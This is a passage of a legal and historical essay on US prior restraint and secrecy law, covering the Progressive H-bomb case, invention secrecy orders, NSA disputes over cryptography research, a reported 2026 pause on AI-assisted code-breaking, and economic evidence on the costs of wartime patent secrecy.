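The leading case on national security is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. Its short unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint is strongly presumed invalid and that the government has a heavy burden to justify one.

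The six justices in the majority each wrote separately and did not agree on what would meet that burden. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster, and gave a nuclear holocaust as a possible example. Justice Stewart asked for "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice White thought the government had failed, at least without a law in which Congress expressly authorised such a ban within suitable limits. That left open whether a statute such as the Atomic Energy Act would make a difference.

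The case also gave judges a reason to check secret evidence for themselves. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted an account by the journalist Ben Bagdikian, who helped to research the *Post*'s defence. When judges asked for the ten worst examples of harm, most were documents that the government had already released. The government then produced one more, a decoded North Vietnamese naval message, and said that publishing it would cost American lives. George Wilson, the *Post*'s Pentagon correspondent, found the same text in a volume of published Senate hearings that he had brought with him.

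### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He had worked out the bomb's design from published sources and interviews, and the government did not argue that he had seen classified documents. On 27 February the magazine's managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

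The department's reviewers concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defence programmes, met the magazine's staff on 2 March and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. Five days later the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the whole article unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily banned publication on 9 March while both sides gathered evidence.

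The government made two claims about privately produced information. The first was the born-secret reading of the Act. James Goodale, a lawyer and media columnist, pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that this reading required no proof that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The second was that officials could classify a collection of public facts if assembling them would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

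The magazine answered that other countries already had the information or could get it. It cited *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which an appeal court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had used magazines, catalogues and conversations to compile reports for Germany on American aircraft production. Its lawyers also argued that the Act was too broad, because it covered everything on its subjects that officials had not released, and too vague, because a citizen could not find out what they had released. Congress had forbidden people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data, but it had not mentioned publishing. The lawyers therefore argued that the Act did not provide the express authorisation Justice White had wanted.

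### Warren's reasons for the injunction

On 26 March 1979, Warren (1979) ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He found that Morland's article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had given the government a statement to the same effect. Warren also thought the skill of assembling the article mattered, because Morland had to know which facts were relevant and fill the gaps with correct guesses.

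Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists who, in the late 1930s, left a simple step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year.

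The judge distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. The Papers were historical, covering events three to twenty years in the past. The government had shown little harm from publishing them beyond embarrassment. This case also involved a specific statute, which he read as covering publication in a magazine. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, an exception recognized in *Near*.

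In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren's main argument for blocking the article was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct.

In this argument, Warren compares the worst outcomes on each side without considering how likely they are. By that reasoning, almost any claim of catastrophe would defeat a free speech claim. He did consider the likelihood of harm elsewhere in the opinion, but he found only that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. Any harm also depended on a foreign government spending years on a weapons programme, whereas an enemy who learns a sailing date can attack the ship at once.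 These findings do not seem to meet Brennan's test, or even Stewart's, which Warren said the government had satisfied.

His argument about the content of the article was stronger. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that publication would show that official secrecy did not work. That political argument is hard to make convincingly without the details, though the magazine could have described how Morland did his research and left out the physics.

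Warren had hoped to avoid ruling, and before issuing the injunction he offered the parties a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The Federation of American Scientists had also urged an out-of-court settlement. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer said the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren believed the injunction was the first of its kind in American history and expected the case to reach the Supreme Court.

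### How the case ended

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. It had learned that two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years, after officials declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb.

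Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) left the injunction in place. He held that an official mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the government could still withhold information it had released earlier. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports, and he concluded that there was "no showing" that the injunction had become ineffective. In effect, he required the magazine to prove that the information was no longer secret, although the government was supposed to have the burden of justifying the ban. He also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles as speculative.

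The appeals court refused to hear the case quickly. In July the Supreme Court declined to order a faster hearing because the magazine had been slow to file its papers. The appeals court heard the arguments on 13 September, almost six months after the injunction.

By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had sent a letter containing substantially the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. On 15 September the Justice Department obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that seemed about to print it. The *Madison Press Connection*, which was not a known recipient of the letter and was not under any court order, printed it the next day.

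On 17 September the Justice Department dropped both cases. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that Knoll regretted the government had taken six months "to end a case it should never have brought", and that he estimated the case had already cost the magazine $150,000. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit decided *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) with the single word "Dismissed". The magazine published Morland's article that November.

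A settlement in September 1980 opened about 95 percent of the secret court papers, and Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone. He refused to make the government pay the magazine's legal costs, by then about $250,000, or to remove his orders from the record.

### What the *Progressive* case decided

Parker (2009) writes in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later rulings on classification. Lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Warren also granted only a preliminary injunction, for which the government had to show just that it was likely to win, and no higher court reviewed his decision.

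The case shows that a federal judge was willing to ban an article written by someone who had never held a government secret, and that he read the Atomic Energy Act as allowing it. It offers much less guidance on the born-secret reading. The House committee noted that Warren never expressly discussed that reading, though it thought he might have tacitly accepted it by holding that the Act was neither vague nor too broad. He found for himself that this article would cause irreparable harm, and added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act. His opinion therefore offers little support for banning Restricted Data whose release would be harmless.

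The case also exposed two practical weaknesses in the government's position. An injunction stops only the people it covers, and the government could not sue everyone who might work out the same design. Going to court also confirmed Morland's account, because Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said in a public statement for the case that the article correctly described the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb.

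The Department of Energy nevertheless told Congress in 1980 that the Act had been an effective legal tool. Representative McCloskey asked its deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases," Fygi answered. The government had some reason to be content without a final ruling, since a court might have struck down a law that could still deter publishers while it remained untested.

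### Why suits over secrecy orders end early

The Invention Secrecy Act has led to even less case law. The government must ask a judge for an injunction to stop a magazine from publishing Restricted Data, but a secrecy order takes effect when the Patent Office issues it. An inventor who objects has to bring the court case, and most inventors under orders have no reason to.

Contractors receive many of the orders, but they have little reason to sue, because they have usually agreed to keep the work secret and can still sell it to the government. They would also have a weak case. H. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told Congress in 1980 that the government can sometimes enjoin a disclosure that breaks an agreement even when the danger is not grave. He said it may have no remedy against someone who made no such agreement unless there is a statute or an extraordinary danger. The constitutional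 question therefore matters most for the few inventors under John Doe orders.

An inventor could break a secrecy order and raise the First Amendment as a defence. The inventor would risk prison, a fine and loss of the patent, and a court would hear the defence only if the government prosecuted, which it had never done by 1980. Foy declined to give Congress the department's view on whether the Act was constitutional, partly because no court had ruled on it.

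Inventors have been more willing to sue for compensation, and a court can decide what an inventor lost without deciding whether the government was entitled to impose the secrecy order.

An inventor who sues while the order is in force cannot describe the invention in open court. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), brought by the physicist who invented the radar coating, an appeals court held that a judge could hear such a case in private if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. Halpern later received his payment, so secrecy alone does not make a trial impossible.

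The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the subject of the lawsuit is a state secret, the court must dismiss the case. Nestor thinks the government would probably succeed if the inventor's claim required it to disclose new classified information.

The state secrets privilege is a particular problem for a First Amendment claim, because the court would have to ask how much harm disclosure would do, and the evidence of that harm is likely to be secret. In principle, the government should lose if it has the burden of proof and withholds its evidence. But if the court dismisses the case instead, the secrecy order stays in force.

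A suit filed after a secrecy order ends faces a different obstacle, which is standing. To be heard in federal court, a plaintiff must have an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The inventors in *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Department of the Air Force* (2015) had applied to patent a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued for compensation and also asked a federal court in Michigan to declare that the order had violated the First Amendment by stopping them from talking to potential customers. The Air Force replied that the order had ended. The court agreed that the ban on their speech was a past injury, so it did not rule on the First Amendment claim.

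Agencies can therefore end a constitutional challenge by lifting the order, whatever their reason. The inventor can then speak freely, but the case leaves no precedent for the next inventor. Nestor compares the problem with *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had put in a chokehold could not seek a ban on chokeholds because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again.

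Suing before an order is issued is no easier, since inventors rarely know that one is coming. Nestor cites an unusual example, *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), in which the plaintiff had applied to patent a cheap way to enrich uranium and wanted a secrecy order. When the Defense and Energy Departments refused, he sued to compel one, and later added a claim for $500 million. The court held that he lacked standing because the danger from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized."

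Nestor thinks this remark casts doubt on all secrecy orders. That seems too strong, because the judge was deciding whether one man could sue over a risk to the whole world, not whether officials could reasonably worry about it. But the remark is in some tension with Warren's willingness to stop an article because it might help another country build a bomb.

Nestor searched two legal databases in March 2025 for First Amendment challenges to secrecy orders and found two relevant cases, *Damnjanovic* and *Clark v. United States* (2014). In *Clark*, the plaintiff represented himself and could not identify any secrecy order against him. None of the published decisions she found settled whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment, though her search would have missed any case still under seal.

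She concludes that the best remaining plaintiff would be an inventor who asks the court to lift an order still in force. That inventor would have to avoid disclosing the invention without permission, get past the state secrets privilege and win before the agency withdrew the order. She recommends that Congress let courts decide the First Amendment claim even after the order ends, and that it improve the procedures for hearing these cases while the invention is still secret.

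### The arguments for and against the two laws

A defender of the Atomic Energy Act can point out that Congress passed a law on a specific subject, the most destructive weapon in existence, whereas the government had no such law in the Pentagon Papers case. Even Justice Brennan was willing to consider a ban on information that would set off a nuclear war. Officials have also released so much information outside the weapons field that the secrecy is much narrower in practice than the Act's words "all data" suggest.

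But this narrowness depends on officials, and the law still covers harmless information on any topic they have not released. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told the House subcommittee that it was "constitutionally unacceptable" for the government to rely on the type of information alone, without proving that publication would cause direct and immediate harm. He thought Congress should exempt information that had become public, whether or not officials had declassified it.

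The Invention Secrecy Act has a different defence, because nobody has to apply for a patent and an inventor is free to publish instead. An inventor who wants a monopoly from the government can be expected to accept the conditions that come with it, including a security review and possible delay. An inventor under a secrecy order can also claim compensation and remains free to speak about everything except that invention.

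This argument would be good if the order only delayed the patent, but the order also stops the inventor from talking about the invention. The Patent Office took the position in 1980 that an inventor who regrets applying cannot withdraw the application and publish. Courts generally do not let the government make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, and an inventor who has never seen the classified list of sensitive technologies can hardly have knowingly agreed to the bargain.

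The government would also have trouble showing that the harm is always grave enough, because the "detrimental" test for secrecy orders is far weaker than Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case. Even Justice Harlan, who dissented in that case and wanted judges to defer to the executive, would have required the head of the department to consider the matter personally. The Defense Department falls short of that by delegating the decision to its patent board, while the Department of Energy's 1998 rule on private work comes closer.

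Nestor adds that the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War that the government had written, so it should be at least as hard to silence inventors about their own work. The comparison helps inventors because the speech is their own, but it is weaker on danger, since a history of the war is very different from instructions for building a weapon.

She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a ban, and that the Act as a whole may therefore be constitutional. But an inventor could still win by showing that one order was unjustified. Someone in William Butement's position would be a strong plaintiff, because a foreign patent had already disclosed his secret invention. An agency facing that lawsuit today would have good reason to lift the order before a judge could rule.

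## Cryptography, the civilian science where secrecy was tried

Cryptography is the science of making and breaking codes. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does both, reading foreign communications and protecting American ones. In 1978 the agency obtained secrecy orders on two privately developed devices but gave both up within months, before anyone took it to court. Its director then sought wider powers over cryptographic research and settled for a voluntary arrangement with academics. In late 2026 the agency returned to the problem because AI models had begun to find weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet.

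### A field the government used to own

President Truman created the NSA in October 1952 with a top-secret memorandum that was still classified in 1980. No director of the agency testified publicly to Congress until 1975. The House Committee on Government Operations repeated a claim that in the late 1950s the agency told the Library of Congress to treat a long-available treatise on German ciphers of the First World War as confidential. The agency reportedly also told William Friedman that one of his own studies was now confidential.

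By the 1970s banks and other companies were storing and sending data by computer and needed codes of their own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, in which each user publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out the best-known version, RSA. Its public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone who can find those two primes can read the messages, but in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to find them when the numbers were large enough.

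Academics and the NSA soon came into conflict. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to a professional society of engineers and threatened scientists with prosecution under the export laws if they discussed their cryptographic research. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. The committee also investigated the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher designed at IBM that the government had adopted for unclassified data. It found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. A shorter key makes a cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

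### The orders on Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device to keep intruders out of computers. In April 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on it at the NSA's request. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors received a secrecy order on a device that scrambled radio conversations.

His university's chancellor, Werner Baum, objected that the order interfered with academic freedom, and the press covered the story. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, responded by creating a senior review board at the agency. The board found Davida's order unwarranted, and the agency had it lifted that summer. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He said that middle managers had made the decision and that the agency had no internal way to challenge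 it.

Inman had authorised the order on the voice scrambler himself, and he defended it. The reviewers had disagreed about whether the device should be secret, and he thought that in such cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". The agency nevertheless lifted the order before the end of the year.

Inman's rule fits badly with the test for private inventions, which is whether disclosure "would" harm national security, not just whether it "might". If the agency's own senior reviewers cannot agree whether an invention is sensitive, the most anyone can say is that disclosure might do harm.

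He also thought the protest over academic freedom was unfair, because an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the invention only for profit. The House committee answered that, according to that year's newspapers, Goodyear scientists had applied to patent a way of destroying PCBs, a class of toxic chemicals, and the company planned to give the patents to the public free. As Inman pointed out, Davida could have avoided the order by publishing, so the Act penalised him for bringing his work to the government.

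### Inman's request for new powers

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He said that the agency might sometimes want to classify research at universities or private companies, but that the government had no power to do so outside the patent and export laws. *Science* reported that the agency would like authority similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which could classify the work of any American and had once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen. Inman hinted that the administration might propose a law.

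The comparison with atomic energy had weaknesses. The Atomic Energy Commission's authority over private ideas was itself in doubt, as its own lawyers had found in the 1960s. Atomic science was also mostly a government secret in 1946, whereas by 1978 cryptography had a federal civilian standard, commercial products and a growing academic literature. A rule that made all new work on ciphers secret at birth would have applied to such work in a bank's computer department. Controls on cryptography would also have had to rely more on secrecy than controls on nuclear weapons do, because a country that knows how to break a cipher needs only computers to do it, whereas building a bomb also takes plutonium or enriched uranium.

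The agency could also gain influence by paying for research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, had already agreed to let the NSA review its grant proposals on cryptography. In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA sponsor $2 million to $3 million of unclassified university research a year so that the NSF could reduce its own support. Inman called the idea "most attractive".

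In August 1980 an NSF official phoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day and said the NSA wanted to fund the work. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money "in the present climate". He wondered what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused, and he expected that he would have no right to a hearing.

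His worry had a legal basis, because the government can ordinarily classify only information it controls, and a research contract is an easy way to give it that control. Rivest had a different objection. He thought the agency was stretching the word "cryptography" to cover Adleman's proposal, which concerned a basic question of computer science, what makes a computation hard or easy. Any rule that singles out code-breaking mathematics has the same difficulty, since much of that mathematics is ordinary number theory and algebra until someone applies it to a code.

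### Voluntary review

A subcommittee of the House committee heard both sides in March 1980. David Kahn, a historian of codes, said that "no limitation should be placed on the study of cryptography", and Davida agreed. Inman told the subcommittee that in 1978 he had at first thought the country clearly needed a new law. He now spoke of working out with academics "what kind of regulation, not necessarily what kind of legislation" would suit both sides.

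He was referring to talks that led to the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education, an association of universities, ran with NSF money. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university leaders and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group rejected compulsory controls and recommended a trial period in which authors would voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or hold it back. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory panel, and could publish even if the panel sided with the agency. Davida, a member of the group, argued in a dissent that the agency had not shown that open research did any damage, and that restraints would leave ordinary people's data less secure.

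The agency accepted the plan, and during the 1980s it objected to only a small share of the papers it saw. Supporters could take this as proof that review did not burden research, but it is poor evidence that review protected any secrets, because an author who expected an objection could avoid one by not sending the paper. Public cryptography meanwhile grew quickly, and its annual conferences drew researchers from many countries. The arrangement seems to have faded without anyone formally ending it.

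The NSA's restraint did not bind other agencies. In 1986 Shamir, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered them to keep it secret. All three were foreigners who had done the work abroad and had already presented it in several countries. The government withdrew the order soon afterwards, reportedly with the NSA's help.

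### The export controls of the 1990s

The government had more power over software, because export law treated encryption programs as munitions. In the early 1990s a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad generally needed a licence, so many companies shipped weak versions with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French graduate student broke one of these keys in eight days on borrowed computers. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong program called PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones to which the government would hold spare keys, but hardly anyone bought it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of appeals judges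 held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before the rehearing, and the constitutional question again went without a final answer.

### The pause of 2026

Most internet encryption still relies on a few hard mathematical problems like the one RSA uses. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology has published replacement standards, called post-quantum cryptography, based on different mathematics. Governments and companies had expected to spend years switching over.

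Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) saying that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

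The talks had been held privately since the summer, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), an exclusive for the news site Axios. At least three companies, the third being Google, told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that their progress was much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it.

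The public learned of this in stages. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. A day later the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a further condition, that the companies confine any later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

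On 6 December Reuters added Google to the list and described rules that the agency was considering. The story, which Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources. They said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had paused in October. Accounts differ on when OpenAI paused. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, says October, apparently confusing OpenAI with Anthropic, while Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, says November. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

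The agency had shown the companies its proposed rules. People in the AI industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

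Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted access to their findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover both the companies' internal and commercial models. An academic who uses a commercial model to test a cipher may therefore face limits even if the government never issues a rule.

### Whether a pause can protect anything

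In a podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case, because the government's interest in it is so strong. He thinks officials were right to decide that they should settle how companies do such work and who sees the results. VandeHei considers the NSA's intervention smart and proactive, and thinks it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle a sudden encryption crisis.

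The opponents mostly argue that the research will happen anyway. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," because foreign companies would be free to do what American ones could not. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) had made a similar point on 30 November, after Anthropic published separate work on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum encryption. He wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers," because cryptography improves when people find its flaws.

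Shafi Goldwasser takes a more qualified position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the theory of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies and security agencies and accepts that researchers should take care over when and how they disclose attacks on systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because delay would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

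Figures in the Reuters story lend this objection some support. One source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause had used up about two thirds of the lead. The calculation is crude, because the 90 days refer to the models' general ability, and a Chinese laboratory would still have to choose the right problem and use the computing power to work on it.

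Soghoian's argument does not address theft, however. A rival who steals a method saves the time and computing power needed to discover it, and no outsider supervises how the companies guard their secrets. That is a good reason to restrict access to finished attacks and tighten security around the people who know them, but a weaker reason to stop looking for attacks, since the weaknesses exist whether or not an American company finds them. The joint statement comes close to this division, keeping the methods secret while making a public case for continued testing.

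Secrecy about an attack also becomes less necessary as people replace the vulnerable cryptography, whereas a bomb design stays dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Once everyone has moved, the old weaknesses will no longer endanger new messages, but they will still help anyone who has stored old encrypted traffic. An intelligence agency probably has a great deal of it, so the NSA could want to keep an attack secret long after the public needs protection from it.

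Soghoian also objected to this double role. According to Wheatley, he told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The right to a first look would serve both purposes, since the agency could use the same finding to repair American systems and to read foreign ones. The conflict was plainer in 1978, when the agency tried to suppress devices that protected people's data and conversations. Their only obvious danger was that foreigners might use them to keep the agency out. The research at issue in 2026 could harm the public directly, so the agency has a much stronger case for some restriction than it had against Davida or Nicolai.

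The clearance rule would fall hardest on foreign staff. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work once it was classified. Shamir and his colleagues faced a milder restriction in 1987. They could keep their own papers, because a secrecy order forbids disclosure but not possession.

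### The legal basis for the requests

The 1978 secrecy orders were issued under a statute that gave inventors notice, an appeal and a claim to compensation. These protections were weak, but the inventors knew which law applied and what it forbade. No comparable legal basis for the 2026 requests has been made public.

| | Secrecy orders, 1978 | Prepublication review, from 1981 | NSA requests and proposed rules, 2026 |
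|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Invention Secrecy Act | None, because authors chose to take part | None announced |
| What it restricted | Disclosure of an invention in a patent application | Publication, if the author agreed | AI research on code-breaking, and under the proposed rules who may do it |
| How a person could object | Petition, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Ask an advisory panel, or publish anyway | No procedure announced |
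| Compensation | Available by claim or lawsuit | None | None announced |
| When it ended | Not until an agency lifted it; yearly renewal began in 1979 | When the author decided to publish | No date announced |

The Invention Secrecy Act is little help to the NSA because it applies only to patent applications. An attack on a cipher is mostly mathematics, which American law does not let anyone patent, and companies can report a weakness without a patent. To bring the research under ordinary classification, the agency would first have to gain control of it by contract, by sharing its own secrets with the researchers or by taking over part of the work. A small company team working closely with the agency would make this easy. Adleman turned down the agency's money in 1980 largely to avoid such control.

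Export law reaches further, because it can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the United States. Reuters noted that the Commerce Department has historically run those controls, and a rule built on them would look different from a clearance system policed by an intelligence agency. Reuters also noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Clearances are normally required for access to the government's secrets, whereas these rules would require them for doing one's own research.

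A request needs no legal basis if the company is free to refuse it, and a company may tell its employees to stop any project. Researchers at Anthropic who are frustrated by the pause have no First Amendment claim against their employer. It is less clear how free the companies are to refuse. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several AI models, which he described as something "like a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects the same government to examine its next model has a strong incentive to agree to its requests.

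In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A company could rely on that decision if the agency had threatened it, but it would have to be willing to sue and to prove a threat made in conversations that both sides have kept private. Altman's public agreement would make such a threat harder for OpenAI to prove.

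The informal method let the agency act within weeks, without describing the weaknesses in a rule or court filing that a foreign government could read. It also let the companies agree to terms that fit their work, which a statute written in 1951 would not have offered. But the Patent Office at least counts its secrecy orders, and agencies have to renew them. If the pause on AI cryptography continues after the companies have replaced the vulnerable codes, nobody outside the agency and the companies has a regular way to find out.

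## What the secrecy cost and what it protected

It is too early to say what the 2026 pause on AI code-breaking harmed or protected, but there is enough evidence on the older secrecy systems to attempt an answer. The evidence on patents is stronger, because the government lifted thousands of secrecy orders at once in 1945 and an economist could later trace what happened to the inventions. Nuclear secrecy never ended this way, so the evidence on it is mostly what other countries built and when.

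### The wartime orders as an experiment

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Daniel Gross of Duke University treated the mass release of 1945 as an experiment. He used the records of three wartime agencies to trace 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications that the Patent Office had ordered secret. By 1979 the office had granted patents on 6,353 of them. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the release had not applied to them.

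Officials did not choose the secret inventions at random. Later patents cited them more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, so simply comparing the two groups would make secrecy seem to help inventions. Gross instead compared firms by how much of their work became secret, and inventions by how long they stayed secret. As a check, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not.

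### Firms that left the field

For each firm and field of technology, Gross calculated the share of the firm's wartime patent applications that became secret. He then checked whether the firm applied for any patents in that field in each five-year period before and after the war. The table shows how the likelihood of applying changed relative to the early 1930s, in percentage points, for a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret, compared with a firm with almost none made secret.

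| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No contract with the main wartime research agency | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Contract with that agency | +12 | +9 | +3 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

The estimates for contractors and for larger firms are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The loss therefore fell mainly on small firms outside the war effort, which had no government customer for inventions they could not sell to anyone else. The heavily affected firms had not been moving away from these fields in the late 1930s, so they probably would have stayed without the secrecy orders. Most of the effect came from firms with very high secrecy rates, and a firm with one secrecy order among many patent applications probably changed little.

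Some firms may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large firms would have been better able to switch, yet they reacted less. That is a reasonable guess, but patent records are not enough to settle it. The 1952 law may also have discouraged some firms, since it made secrecy orders a permanent risk.

The evidence on sales is weaker. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Of the 45 terms that first appeared in secret patents, none was in the 1944 catalogue and one was in the 1946 edition, compared with about one in ten of the others. By 1955 the two groups were nearly equal, at 13 and 15 percent. At the rate for the other terms, only four or five of the 45 would have appeared in 1944, so the result depends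 on very few terms.

### Inventions that did not follow

To measure the effect on other inventors, Gross used the fact that the secrecy orders all ended at about the same time. An order on a 1940 application delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while an order on a 1945 application hardly delayed it. He compared each year's secret patents with others from the same field and year, and checked whether any later patent had cited each one by 1979.

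He found no difference for all firms together. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to attract a citation than those from 1940, relative to ordinary patents of the same age. Patents that officials had reviewed and cleared did not show this pattern. Contractors' patents didn't either, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers.

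Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap faded after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause the original ideas to be permanently forgotten.

He could not measure the effect on American invention as a whole. Before, during and after the war, the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing faster than fields with none, so a loss caused by secrecy would be hard to see.

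### Whether the orders kept technology hidden

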